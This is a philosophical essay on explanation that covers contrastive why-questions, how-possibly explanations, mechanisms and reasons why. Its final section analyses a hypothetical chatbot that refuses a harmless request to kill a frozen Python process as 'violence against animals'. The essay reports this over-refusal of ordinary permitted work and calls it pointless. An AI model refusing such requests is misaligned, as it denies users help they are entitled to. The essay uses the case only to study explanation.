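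The answer about syphilis is complete only if Smith and Jones were alike in other relevant respects. The computer scientist Tim Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, describes a stricter condition from Germund Hesslow that reflects this requirement. On Hesslow's account, a lit cigarette in the hay adequately explains why one barn burned down when others did not, because the other barns would have burned if someone had dropped a cigarette in them, and this barn would not have burned without one. Oxygen isn't an adequate explanation, because the other barns had it too.

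By that standard, syphilis doesn't adequately explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, because Jones would probably not have developed paresis even if he had caught syphilis. Suppose that paresis requires both syphilis and some unknown factor, which Smith had. If Jones had the factor too, then syphilis was the only difference that mattered, and the answer is complete. If he lacked it, syphilis was only one of two differences that mattered. Medical researchers don't yet know whether Jones had the factor.

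Gijsbers splits the paresis question into two, one about each man. He thinks syphilis explains Smith's paresis even though it made paresis only somewhat likely. For readers who disagree, he offers a weaker standard, by which it may be enough to explain one man's case fully and leave room for an explanation of the other's. Jones's case is fully explained because paresis requires syphilis, which he never had. This standard fits the way doctors talk about paresis, but it allows us to call the contrast explained even when we can't say why Smith developed paresis when most people with syphilis don't.

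### Is "rather than" just "and not"?

All these accounts assume that contrastive questions differ in kind from plain why-questions. Dennis Temple denied this in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988). Anyone who asks "why P rather than Q?" already accepts that P is true and Q is false. According to Temple, they are just asking why "P and not Q" is true. That is an ordinary proposition, so a theory of plain why-questions can account for the question. John Carroll defended a similar reduction in 1997, on which we explain the contrast by explaining P and explaining not-Q.

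Lipton replied that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact itself. One evening he went to see *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If the reduction were correct, an explanation of the contrast would have to include an explanation of the fact.

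Carroll answered that Lipton's preference for contemporary plays does explain why he went to *Jumpers*. That is hard to accept, because someone can prefer contemporary plays to old ones and hate both. Gijsbers imagines a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says he does it because putting his hand in a fire would hurt even more. This might explain why he uses the knife rather than the fire, but not why he is stabbing himself.

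Hitchcock's rule offers a better defence of the reduction. Under this rule, explaining why Lipton went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* means explaining why he went to *Jumpers*, given that he went to one of the two. His preference may then be explanation enough. Gijsbers (2011) argued that this defence gives up what the reduction was meant to show. The contrastive question lets the speaker take "*Jumpers* or *Candide*" for granted, which the plain question doesn't, and the reduction doesn't explain why. There are also no longer two things to explain, because if we know that Lipton went to exactly one of the plays, whatever explains why he went to *Jumpers* also explains why he did not go to *Candide*.

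Lipton also claimed that a contrast can be harder to explain than the fact alone. Kate's good essay may explain why she won a prize but not why she won it rather than Frank, who also wrote a good one. Gijsbers rejects this, arguing that if other people wrote good essays, the quality of Kate's essay doesn't explain her prize either, because it doesn't set her apart from them.

Temple is right that the question "why P rather than Q?" requires P to be true and Q to be false. But a correct answer also depends on what the questioner lets us take as given, which "P and not Q" leaves out.

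### Does every why-question have a hidden foil?

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel thought that every why-question has a contrast, even if nobody mentions it. Kareem Khalifa calls himself "a card-carrying explanatory contrastivist". He points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. "Why did Jane do well in chemistry?" can mean either, so we don't know what to explain until we supply a contrast.

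Paul Humphreys objected that someone might ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it didn't burn red. Contrastivists can easily answer that the foil is any other colour. But suppose the questioner rejects every suggested foil, whether a blue flame or some other green object, and only wants to know why there is a green flame. A contrastivist can still say that the foil is the absence of a green flame. David-Hillel Ruben called this sort of "rather than not" "a tedious pleonasm". A foil is useful because it lets us take something for granted, and this one only lets us take for granted that there is a green flame or there isn't, which is true whatever happens.

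Gijsbers thinks that the two sides can agree. Someone who insists on a question with no foil is asking for everything that made a difference to there being a green flame, and nobody could ever supply that. Each contrastive explanation is part of that full explanation. Contrastive questions, he adds, don't have full answers either. In his example, a man sees his colleague Peter fall past his office window and asks why Peter is falling rather than safely inside. The answer includes that Peter jumped from the roof, that he was suicidal, that he had not seen a psychiatrist because he had distrusted doctors ever since they amputated the wrong leg, and that there were no angels to catch him. The list has no natural end. Gijsbers concludes that the remaining dispute is about how to use the word "explanation". In 2011 he had instead held that all explanations are contrastive.

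That settles less than it seems to, because it leaves open a question about language, namely whether an explanation that doesn't fit the contrast is false or is true but misleading. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) notes that many philosophers believe that the truth of an explanatory claim, "or at least the felicity", depends on contrast. For example, "Susan was arrested because she stole the bicycle" sounds right if the alternative is that she bought it, but wrong if the alternative is that she stole a television, since the police would have arrested her for that too.

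Carroll (2020), in *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?*, rejects the Contrastivity Thesis, which says that the truth of an explanation sentence depends on a contrast that the context determines. He also rejects the Relevance Thesis, which says that its truth depends on a relevance relation that the context selects. Van Fraassen defended elements of both. One can reject both theses and still agree that questioners have contrasts in mind and that good answers respond to them.

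Everyday examples give conflicting evidence about whether contrast affects an explanation's truth or only whether it is worth giving. In Hilton's hammer and watch example, the new context made people rate the explanation lower without making them doubt it. But "Clyde married *Bertha* because he wanted the inheritance" sounds false, not just unhelpful, when marrying anyone would have secured the inheritance.

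### "Rather than" and "but" in a causal model

Miller turns Lipton's condition into a formal definition, mainly so that AI researchers can state which contrast a system's explanation addresses. He distinguishes *counterfactual* questions ("Why P rather than Q?"), which are about one situation and a foil that didn't happen in it, from *bi-factual* questions ("Why P here but Q there?"), which are about two actual situations. In a bi-factual question, he calls Q the *surrogate*.

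He works with structural causal models, which consist of variables and functions that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. His small example is a program that receives a picture of an arthropod and names the type from five features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
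| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

If the features don't match any row, the program outputs "unknown". The features cause the program's output, although an animal is a bee because of its genes.

Suppose the program sees a picture with the features in the third row and outputs "bee". Each of the five features is a cause of that output, because changing any one of them alone makes the output "unknown". To explain why the program said "bee" rather than "fly", we look for a contrastive cause, which Miller defines as a pair of values of the same variables. The actual value must be at least part of a cause of "bee", and the other value must be at least part of a cause of "fly" in some situation that the model allows. The two values must also differ, which is Lipton's difference condition.

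We can now go through the columns. A bee and a fly both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so these features fail the last requirement. That leaves two pairs:

⟨stinger: yes, stinger: no⟩ and ⟨wings: 4, wings: 2⟩

The program said "bee" rather than "fly" because the picture showed a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have two wings and no stinger. If we ask why it said "bee" rather than "beetle", the answer also includes the number of eyes, and if we ask why it said "bee" rather than "spider", the answer includes all five features.

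Miller uses the example against Temple's reduction. If we know only that the picture showed four wings, we can't fully explain the output "bee", because that takes all five features. But Miller thinks we can still give a perfectly satisfactory answer to why it was "bee" rather than "fly": there were four wings instead of two. This goes a little too far, because if we change the picture to show two wings but leave the stinger, the program outputs "unknown". The number of wings is a correct part of the answer, but we have to change both the wings and the stinger to get from "bee" to "fly".

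The reduction also fails when we have full knowledge. The full explanation of "bee" lists five features. To explain why the output was not "fly", one mismatch is enough, so we might mention only the stinger. If we join these two explanations, we have all the facts about the bee, but we can't tell from them that the number of wings matters to the contrast and the number of legs doesn't. The same problem arises when we ask why the program called one picture a bee but another a fly. Two full explanations would list ten feature values, and the reader would have to compare them to find the two features that differ.

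People ask "but" questions when two cases seem alike and turn out differently. Miller cites a study in which doctors using a diagnostic program wanted to see earlier patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. The cases can also come from different versions of a program, as when someone asks why an update changed the result for the same picture. People can also ask these questions when the outcomes are the same but they expected them to differ.

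An extension of Miller's example shows that the two kinds of question can have different numbers of contrastive causes. A second program checks labels that people have attached to the pictures. A picture fails if its label names a different type from the one the first program found, and it passes if it has no label. Picture J shows a bee and has no label, so it passes. If we ask why J passed rather than failed, there are three contrastive causes, because it would have failed with the label "spider", "beetle" or "fly", and nothing in the question favours one over the others. Now suppose picture K also shows a bee, but someone has labelled it "fly". If we ask why J passed but K failed, there is only one pair to cite, because K's actual label replaces the three possible ones.

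## How do how-questions differ from why-questions?

In 1952 a Canadian magazine printed a story about a baseball game in Victoria, British Columbia. A radio announcer described a long fly ball that was about to hit the centre-field fence high up, then said that the fielder was under it and had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't work out how. The spectators knew that the fielder had run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's high platform at the back of centre field.

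In *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, William Dray (1957) used this catch to challenge the assumption that every explanation answers a why-question. We could ask why the fielder made the catch, and if he had been making little effort all season, the answer might be that the club had threatened to cut his pay. But the listeners wanted to know how he could have reached the ball. His motives wouldn't have explained that, and neither would the fact that fielders usually catch long fly balls, which the listeners already knew.

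### Showing that something was possible

The listeners had good reason to think the catch was impossible, because nobody can jump twenty feet. But the announcer was reliable, so they also had good reason to think it had happened. Explaining the catch by the platform removes this conflict. Dray calls this kind of explanation *how-possibly*, and contrasts it with a *why-necessarily* explanation, which shows that something had to happen in the circumstances. The platform doesn't show that the catch had to happen, because the fielder could still have stayed on the ground, or climbed the ladder and dropped the ball.

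The platform explains the catch because it removes the listeners' reason for thinking that the catch was impossible. One might object that it explains nothing and only corrects their beliefs about the ballpark. Dray agrees that it corrects their beliefs, but points out that not every correction would have explained the catch. If they had also been wrong about the score, learning the right score would have left them just as puzzled.

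Historians often give explanations of this sort. In 1640 the Privy Council decided to dissolve the Short Parliament, although the Earl of Strafford, who had great influence, opposed it. The historian Maurice Ashley explained this by pointing out that Strafford and Archbishop Laud arrived late at the meeting. Their lateness shows how the Council could have decided on a dissolution when we would have expected Strafford to prevent it, but it doesn't show why the other councillors wanted one.

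Dray adds a case that involves no human action, because readers might suspect that he wanted to protect free human action from scientific laws. A man hears that an avalanche has destroyed the resort he visits every year, and protests that those hills never get enough snow for a decent day's skiing. The answer is that the winter was exceptionally severe. Avalanches are as subject to scientific laws as anything else, but the man is still asking how there could have been one.

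The words "possible" and "impossible" don't reliably mark how-possibly explanations. Élie Halévy explained why Parliament didn't extend the protection an Act of 1815 gave corn growers. The Act already banned imports when the price was below 80 shillings a quarter, and the price was barely above 50, so there was nothing to extend. Halévy says an extension was "impossible", but his is a why-necessarily explanation, because he is showing that things had to turn out as they did.

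Dray expected his critics to say that a how-possibly explanation is just an incomplete why-explanation, because it mentions one necessary condition, such as the platform, and leaves out the other conditions and the laws. He replied that it can completely answer its own question. If we answer a why-question with one cause out of many and someone objects, we may have to add more causes to answer the same question better. But someone who has heard about the platform and demands conditions that guaranteed the catch is asking a different question. Dray does grant that it always makes sense to ask why after a how-possibly explanation, whereas someone who knows why a thing had to happen can't still wonder how it could have.

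### Hempel's reply

Hempel thought that Dray had identified a *pragmatic* aspect of explanation, one that depends on the beliefs of the person who asks. In Hempel's example, a friend reports that his teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch, and we ask how it could have, because we believe that metal doesn't melt at so low a temperature. To answer, Hempel says, we have to find the assumptions behind the question and show either that one of them is false or that they don't rule out the event. We can point out that some metals, such as Wood's alloy, do melt in hot punch. If we then establish that the spoon was a trick spoon made of such a metal, we have an ordinary explanation by laws of why it melted.

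The philosopher John Passmore had gone further in a review of Dray's book. He held that anyone who answers a how-possibly question with more than a guess is already sketching a why-necessarily explanation. Hempel found this basically sound, provided the sketch may instead explain why the event was probable.

The teaspoon fits this view better than the catch, because a spoon of Wood's alloy in hot enough punch is bound to melt. Suppose the catch had no chance of happening without the platform and one chance in twenty with it, since few fielders would think of the ladder in time. Citing the platform then answers the listeners' question but leaves the catch very improbable. Adding that the fielder climbed the ladder makes the catch more probable, but the listeners, who already know that he caught the ball, can work that out.

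Hempel himself describes an exception in a footnote. Someone believes that spilling salt always brings bad luck within three days, and asks how he could have escaped it. We can only tell him that his belief is false. Hempel says no why-necessarily explanation of the person's escape is available.

The platform removes no puzzle for a spectator who could see it all along, but an explanation can depend on a set of assumptions without depending on a person. We can write down what the listeners assumed about the fence, the field and how high people can jump. Logic and probability then determine whether the platform removes the conflict between these assumptions and the catch, and someone who was never puzzled can work out the answer. Van Fraassen likewise relates why-questions to a body of accepted information K. So Hempel has shown that a how-possibly question needs such a body of assumptions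 to be definite, but not that it falls outside the logic of explanation.

He also noticed that people often use "why" for questions of this sort, as when they ask why the Leaning Tower of Pisa doesn't fall over. Another example is why the sky is dark at night. The astronomer Heinrich Olbers argued in 1826 that in an unchanging universe, with stars distributed in much the same way everywhere, the whole sky should be enormously bright and the Earth hotter than 10,000°F. Hempel answers that the universe is expanding rather than unchanging, and that the expansion weakens the light from very distant stars. (Cosmologists now give more weight to the universe's finite age, which means that light from most of it has not had time to arrive.) Hempel's answer removes the reason for expecting a bright sky and also explains why the sky is dark.

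### Kinds of how-question

A how-question can ask for the steps in doing something or for the manner of doing it. In a joke from Jaworski (2007), *The logic of how-questions*, a police captain radios headquarters that a bomb will explode in four minutes and asks how to disarm it. Headquarters replies, "Very carefully!" The captain wanted a series of steps, but headquarters told him only the manner in which to carry them out.

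Jaworski distinguishes several things that "how" can ask for. He illustrates manner, method and means with the biblical story of Judith, who killed the general Holofernes, though he allows her to use poison instead of a sword. We can extend the example to the other kinds:

| What "how" asks for | A possible answer to "How did Judith kill Holofernes?" |
|---|---|
| Manner | With a mixture of revulsion and determination |
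| Method | With a mixture of bile and snake venom |
| Means | With a mixture of seduction and cunning |
| Mechanism | The venom blocked the signals from his nerves to his muscles, and he stopped breathing |
| Removal of a puzzle (how could she, when his army surrounded him?) | His soldiers let her in because she pretended to have changed sides |

Someone who asks about manner wants a more specific description of something already described. Being red is a way of being coloured, and playing tactically is a way of playing chess. If someone asks how Madeleine plays, we can answer "very well" or "tactically", depending on whether they are interested in her skill or her style. Such answers describe what happened in more detail, but they don't usually explain it.

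Means, methods and mechanisms all involve steps. Means can come before the end they serve, while the steps of a method make up the activity. For example, getting into a car is a means to driving it, but changing gear is part of the method of driving. The steps of a mechanism also make up the activity, but they are processes, such as the chemical changes in an eye, rather than things somebody does.

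Jaworski calls the removal of a puzzle *cognitive resolution*, and represents a request for it as ⟨Z, Y, X, R⟩. X is the *scene*, the set of claims that the context supplies. Y, the *foreground*, contains the claims in X that the questioner puts forward, and Z, the *focus*, is the part of Y that seems impossible or improbable. R is a relation of falsification. A proposition A bears R to the scene if the truth of A would falsify some claim in X other than the focus. If P is the focus, a direct answer has the form "P because A".

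In the baseball case the scene includes these claims:

- The fielder caught the ball twenty feet up (the focus).
- He had nothing to stand on.
- Nobody can jump twenty feet.
- Given the other claims, it is very improbable that he caught the ball.

"There was a platform" is a direct answer because it makes the second claim false. "The announcer made it up" denies the focus, so it corrects the question instead of answering it. "He just did" also rejects the question, by implying that no answer of the kind the listeners want exists. That would be a poor reply here, but it may be right if someone asks how one atom managed to decay while another of the same kind, under the same conditions, did not.

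The definition needs two corrections. Suppose the listeners also believed that the fielder had broken his leg that morning. "There was a platform" still falsifies a claim in the scene, so it still counts as a direct answer, but it leaves the focus improbable because a man with a broken leg can't run up a ladder. We should therefore also require that the rest of the scene no longer makes the focus improbable once the false claim is removed.

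The definition is also too strict. In one of Jaworski's examples, someone explains how she noticed a toddler in the middle of a commotion by saying that she had been listening to the nursery monitor. Jaworski takes this to falsify the assumption that she was unlikely to notice the child. But she was unlikely to notice the child given only the commotion, and that is still true once we know about the monitor, so her answer adds a fact without correcting an assumption. Hempel had allowed for such cases, in which all the questioner's assumptions are true and a further fact makes the event less improbable.

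One reply can answer two of these questions at once. Jaworski imagines that you have to get a Steinway to an eleventh-floor flat, but it doesn't fit in the lift and the stairs are narrow. How will you do it? You take off the legs, stand the piano on its straight side on a blanket, lay long boards up the middle of the stairs, and haul it up with some friends, one flight at a time. These steps are a method, and they also remove the reason for thinking that it can't be done.

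Since we use "how" to ask for so many things, we may wonder whether the word is ambiguous, like "bank", or has a single broad meaning that the context makes more definite. Sæbø (2016), in *“How” questions and the manner–method distinction*, argues that the structure of the rest of the sentence also matters. His examples come from Beauty and the Beast, in which Belle's love turns the Beast into a prince. "Belle kissed the Beast" specifies what she did, and an adverb such as "tenderly" describes that action further. "Belle turned the Beast into a prince" specifies only the result of something she did, and adding "by kissing him" specifies what she did.

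In Sæbø's formal analysis, "how" has the same meaning in questions about manner and questions about method, and the difference comes from the verb phrases. A manner is an adjunct, an optional addition to the verb phrase, while a method is an argument, which fills a place that the verb phrase leaves open. This is why "How did Belle turn the Beast into a prince?" is so readily understood as a question about method. Context must still decide some cases, since "How did Judith kill Holofernes?" can be about her method or her manner.

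### How does it work?

The enzyme sucrase splits table sugar, or sucrose, into glucose and fructose. How does it work? Jaworski quotes a biology textbook's account of enzymes in general, which we can apply to this one:

1. The enzyme has a pocket, called the active site, which is empty to begin with.
2. A sucrose molecule enters the site, and weak bonds hold it there.
3. The site changes shape and fits snugly around the molecule.
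4. In the site, the sucrose splits into glucose and fructose.
5. The enzyme releases them, and the site is free for the next molecule.

The explanandum is an activity that the enzyme repeats many times, not a single event. The steps make up the activity, whereas a frost causes a crack from outside. The answer has to include what each part does and in what order, so a list of the parts would not be enough. An account of how a language model computes an answer would also need such steps.

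Jaworski writes a mechanism as an ordered list of steps ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩ that stands in a certain relation to the activity. The steps must contribute to the activity and take place during it, but he doesn't define contribution any further. His theory therefore has the same gap as van Fraassen's, where any relation could count as relevance. We can narrow the gap with Woodward's idea of intervention. If another molecule occupies the active site without reacting, it keeps the sucrose out and the splitting stops, so sucrose entering the site is a step in the mechanism. If a change to some other part of the enzyme makes no difference to the splitting, we have no reason to mention that part.

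Another how-question is "How did it come about?", which calls for the stages in order. Dray cites Chester Wilmot, who sets out in his history of the Second World War to tell how Hitler was overthrown and how Russia came to dominate Europe. Dray thinks that this is closer to explaining why than to explaining how-possibly, because a complete account of the stages would make the outcome just as predictable as a complete account of the causes. For sucrase, the matching question would be how the enzyme evolved, which the five steps don't answer.

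### Three questions about one radiator

Suppose that the owner of the cracked radiator remembers that a garage filled the cooling system with antifreeze in October. We can now ask three questions about the same crack:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the radiator crack, rather than stay whole? | The temperature fell to 10°F, and the system had almost no antifreeze left in it. |
| How did it crack? | Water froze in the narrow tubes and expanded by about nine per cent. The ice left too little room and the pressure split a tube. |
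| How could it have cracked, when the garage had put in antifreeze? | A hose had been leaking since November, and the owner had kept topping up the system with plain water. |

The leaking hose removes the owner's reason for thinking the radiator was safe, but it doesn't by itself explain why the radiator cracked last night, since plain water does no harm in mild weather. The frost explains why it cracked last night, but that answer will baffle an owner who still believes antifreeze was protecting the radiator. Someone who accepts both answers may not know that water expands when it freezes, and so may not see how cold weather can break metal.

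The lack of antifreeze is one of the causes given in answer to the why-question. It also helps answer the owner's how-possibly question, because it contradicts something the owner believed. If the car had never had any antifreeze and the owner had known this, the crack would have had the same immediate causes, but the owner would not have been puzzled.

Miller ranks questions by the causal knowledge they require. To answer a what-question, we may only need to know which things tend to go together. To answer a how-question, we need to identify the causes without which the event would not have happened. Why-questions require the most knowledge, because we also have to work out what would have happened in situations that never arose.

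This ranking fits how-questions about the causes of an event, but not the other kinds. One fact about a hose is enough to answer the owner's how-possibly question, while answering a question about a mechanism can require more knowledge than answering a why-question. Doctors in 1900 could say that a patient's headache had gone because she had taken aspirin, and what would probably have happened if she hadn't, but nobody discovered how aspirin works until the 1970s.

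### Does every explanation answer a why-question?

Van Fraassen identifies explanations with answers to why-questions. Salmon agreed in 1984 that every request for a scientific explanation can be phrased as a why-question, but he had changed his mind by 1989. The philosopher Jan Faye also rejects the thesis. His argument in *Explanation Explained* starts with ordinary speech, in which people ask one another to explain how a computer works, how to get to Florence, or what a remark means.

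This doesn't settle much, because Hempel had already said that his theory of scientific explanation wasn't meant to cover every use of "explain", such as explaining how to bake a Sachertorte. But his remark doesn't support the thesis either. As Faye points out, the thesis is true by definition if we count only answers to why-questions as scientific explanations.

Faye's better argument is that we can't always restate a request for a scientific explanation as a why-question without changing its meaning, although defenders of the thesis claim we can. "How did the universe begin?" is about what happened at the start, whereas "Why did the universe begin?" is about what caused it. Some requests can be restated. "What is the spider's web for?", for example, may mean the same as "Why does the spider make a web?" But a translation that works also works in reverse, so it gives us no reason to treat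 the why-question as the basic one.

In a later paper, *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, Faye considers the weaker thesis that the answer to a how-question could also answer some why-question, even if the two questions differ in meaning. How-possibly questions fit this thesis. For example, "They navigate by the stars" answers both "How is it possible for birds that fly at night to find their way to Africa?" and "Why is it possible for them to find their way?"

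The match has two drawbacks. The topic of the new why-question is that the birds *can* find their way, not that they do. It also leaves out what the questioner found puzzling. For example, "Why was it possible for the fielder to catch the ball?" has many true answers, including that he had two working hands. We can exclude this answer only by adding to the context that the listeners were worried about the height of the fence.

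Faye thinks other how-questions fail even the weaker test. His example, taken from Salmon, is how mammals other than bats came to be in New Zealand. The answer is that people arrived by boat and later imported other animals. Replacing "how" with "why" gives a question about reasons, and the answer is that people wanted to use the animals (except for the mice and rats). Faye concludes that the story about the boats answers no why-question but is still an explanation, because it solves a problem scientists had.

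But this example tests only the why-question we get by replacing "how" with "why". We could also ask why New Zealand has land mammals other than bats today, when it had none a thousand years ago. "Because people brought them by boat" answers that question well. So the example doesn't refute the weaker thesis, which requires only that some why-question fit.

The weaker thesis is hard to refute because so little is needed for it to be true. Given an answer that relates one fact to another, we can usually construct a why-question to match. But that may not be the question somebody asked, and we need the original question to tell whether the answer is complete. The five steps about sucrase could be part of an answer to why sugar breaks down so fast in the gut, but a complete answer would also include how fast it would break down without the enzyme. A student who asked how the enzyme works may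 have wanted only the five steps.

For Faye, an explanation informs us about one fact by relating it to others. "Two o'clock" does not explain what time it is, because it states a single fact. He also says that the same words can be a description on one occasion and an explanation on another. "They fly" only describes how birds get to Africa, because everyone knows it. If nobody had known whether they fly by night or stop to rest, an account of this would be an explanation.

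This makes the distinction depend too much on what is generally known. Biologists' account of how birds navigate is still an explanation once it appears in every schoolbook, though people may no longer need it.

### Explanations that nobody asked for

Faye regards explaining as an act of communication and says that an explanation always has an audience, which includes at least the person who raised the question. That person may also answer it, as when a scientist solves her own problem. But textbooks contain many explanations that no reader requested, and a lecturer may explain the tides to students who have never wondered about them. Someone may even come across an explanation before learning of the fact it explains, as when a visitor to the ballpark notices the ladder on the morning before the game.

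These cases are a problem only if an explanation has to answer a question that somebody has asked. Hempel described a scientific explanation as a *potential* answer to a why-question. If a question is an abstract object, as Belnap and Steel thought, it has the same direct answers whether or not anyone puts it into words. The tides had an explanation before there were people to ask about them. On this view, we still need a question to judge the lecturer's explanation, but we can take that question from the lecture even if no student asked it.

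A how-possibly explanation does not require anyone to be puzzled. Here too, it is enough to specify the assumptions that make the outcome seem impossible. Relative to the belief that the fielder had nothing to stand on, the platform explains how the catch was possible, even if everyone at the ground knew about the platform.

### Skow's reasons why

Bradford Skow goes further in separating explanations from acts of explaining. In *Reasons Why* (2016), he argues that philosophers should study the reasons why things happen, which exist whether or not anyone cites them. According to Lawler's *Levels of Reasons Why and Answers to Why Questions* (2019), Skow's theory concerns why-questions about particular events, and the basic form of an answer is "One reason why p is that q."

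Suppose someone strikes a match and it lights. The fact that someone struck it is a reason why it lit. The presence of oxygen is a reason why striking it had this effect. Skow calls a fact a *second-level* reason if it is a reason why some other fact is a reason why the event occurred. The presence of oxygen is also a reason why the match lit, so one fact can be a reason at both levels.

Skow thinks that laws are different. A rock that someone drops from a height of one metre hits the ground at about 4.4 metres per second. With d for the height, g for the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and s for the speed, the law is

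s = √(2dg)

which gives √(2 × 1 × 9.8) ≈ 4.4. The height is a reason why the rock landed at that speed. The law is a reason why the height is a reason, but Skow denies that it is itself a reason why the rock landed at that speed. Only causes and *grounds* can be that, he says, where a ground is a fact in virtue of which another holds, as a ball is coloured in virtue of being red.

If Skow is right, Hempel's model is wrong to make the law part of the answer to the original why-question. People often mention the law when they answer the question about the rock, and Skow agrees that this is a good thing to say. But he thinks the law answers a further question the listener was about to ask, namely what the height has to do with the speed. Similarly, if someone asks whether Connor is coming to the party and hears "No, he's sick", only "no" answers the question, and "he's sick" answers the "why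 not?" that would have come next.

Skow uses the same argument against mathematical explanations. Jane has three children and 23 strawberries, and she fails to share the strawberries equally without cutting any. The philosopher Marc Lange says that part of the explanation is that 23 isn't divisible by three. Skow replies that Jane failed for only two reasons, the number of children and the number of strawberries, and that the arithmetic is a reason why these two facts are reasons.

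Several critics, including Lange, dispute Skow's distinction. Lawler accepts for the sake of argument that laws are not reasons why events happen, but argues that they can still be part of the answer to a why-question. When Skow charges Hempel and his successors with confusing the two levels, he assumes that a correct answer contains only reasons why the event happened, which Hempel never agreed to.

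Lawler then argues against the assumption. The law can be part of the answer to the original question even though it also answers the further one. If I say that I parked next to the only building in the street with a blue roof, I tell you both where the car is and how to recognise the building. The law can also be part of the answer without being an answer by itself. If someone asks how you rescued a drowning woman, you might say that you jumped in, swam five metres, grabbed her and brought her ashore. "I swam five metres" is part of that answer, although it wouldn't answer the question on its own.

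These replies show only that the law could be part of the answer. Lawler offers two further arguments that it is. One is that Skow's answer about the strawberries is incomplete for someone who doesn't know that 23 isn't divisible by three. But a child may also not know what a strawberry is, and a definition of strawberries is not part of why Jane failed.

Her other argument is that a why-question asks what the event depends on, and that the speed of the rock depends on the law as well as on the height. This is more convincing, but it seems to conflict with what she has granted to Skow. If the speed depends on the law, it is hard to see why the law isn't one of the reasons why the rock landed at that speed. The argument is therefore a better objection to Skow's claim that only causes and grounds are such reasons.

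Skow's distinction still helps us understand how-questions. Someone who knows that the frost cracked the radiator may ask how a cold night can break metal. "Water expands when it freezes" explains what the frost had to do with the crack, so on Skow's theory it is a second-level reason. The distinction also bears on Hempel and Scriven's dispute over whether the neighbour's reply was complete. Scriven was right that it was complete if the owner asked only why the radiator cracked, but it was incomplete if the owner also wanted to know how frost can crack a radiator.

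## What is there to explain when an AI system gives an output?

Suppose a programmer types "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" into a chatbot. Python is a programming language, and killing a process means forcing a running program to stop. The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with violence against animals." The programmer asks a colleague why it refused.

The chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the network, called *weights*. Developers set the weights by training, which means running the network on examples and adjusting the weights so that its outputs fit the examples better.

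### One refusal, six questions

The programmer's question could be any of these:

| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did the chatbot refuse rather than help? | Its replies to requests that differ from hers in one respect, such as "stop" in place of "kill" |
| Why did it refuse in these words rather than others? | The wording of its other refusals, and of the refusals among its training examples |
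| How did the network compute the reply? | Measurements of the network's internal states, and changes in the reply when someone alters those states |
| Why does the model refuse harmless requests like this in general? | How often it refuses hundreds of harmless requests, with and without violent words |
| Why did training produce this tendency? | The training data and procedure, and ideally a second model that developers trained on different data |
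| Was it right to refuse? | What the request meant, what harm a helpful reply could do, and what the chatbot is for |

Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so one reply to each version of the request isn't enough to show whether the wording made a difference. Suppose the programmer sends each version 100 times and gets 30 refusals with "kill" and none with "stop". The word "kill" then explains why she got a refusal when a user who wrote "stop" would have got help, but not why she got one this time when the same request usually gets a helpful reply. That difference came only from the random draw. Computers normally generate such draws by a fixed procedure, so an engineer who had recorded the starting value could trace this one, but the programmer would learn nothing about her request from that.

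Someone who asks about the wording takes the refusal for granted. The word "Python" may explain why the reply mentions animals rather than people, even if the chatbot would also have refused to kill any other process. Someone who asks about the computation is asking for a mechanism, like the five steps by which sucrase splits sugar.

The question of why the model refuses such requests in general is about a pattern, and what explains one refusal may not explain the pattern. For example, the company that runs the chatbot may have added a hidden instruction to refuse anything violent. That could explain why the model refused the programmer, but not why the same model refuses such requests on other companies' sites that have no such instruction.

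If the pattern comes from training, we can ask what in the training produced it. Perhaps the examples often paired "kill" with a refusal and rarely with a question about computers. Developers could test this by adding harmless uses of the word and training the model again. *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a real case. Some face recognition systems were far less accurate for people with darker skin, and researchers traced this to training data of mainly lighter-skinned faces. More representative data made the gap much smaller. Buijsman reads this as an answer to why the gap was so large rather than much smaller.

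The question of whether the refusal was right doesn't ask for an explanation, although people often ask it with "why". Complete answers to the other five questions would not settle it. The model may have refused exactly as its developers trained it to, but the refusal was still pointless because nobody was going to hurt a snake.

### How researchers sort the questions

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, defines a scientific explanation as an answer to a question of the form "Why φ?", though only as a first approximation. He then sorts explanations of machine learning by what they explain and what they explain it with. He distinguishes five things: the system in the world (S), the data that developers collect from it (D), the function from inputs to outputs (F), the model that computes this function (M), and the training procedure (O). An account of one output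 in terms of the trained model has the form

M → output

with the explanans on the left and the explanandum on the right. An account of why the model refuses a whole class of requests, in terms of its training, has the form

{D, O} → F

Räz uses this scheme to argue that ordinary users may need a model's inner workings as part of the explanans, even if they may not want those workings explained. This corrects the common claim that such users have no interest in the inner workings. The programmer doesn't care about the weights for their own sake, but the best explanation of the refusal she received may have to mention what the network computes from the word "kill".

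Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. He reports that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, which they select in biased ways, and they find causes more satisfying than statistics. They also explain things in conversation, adapting an explanation to what they think the listener believes. Miller complains that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

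His advice suits the programmer, who will be happier with "It was the word 'kill'" than with a refusal rate. But a developer who asks about the general pattern needs the refusal rate, because that is what she wants to explain.

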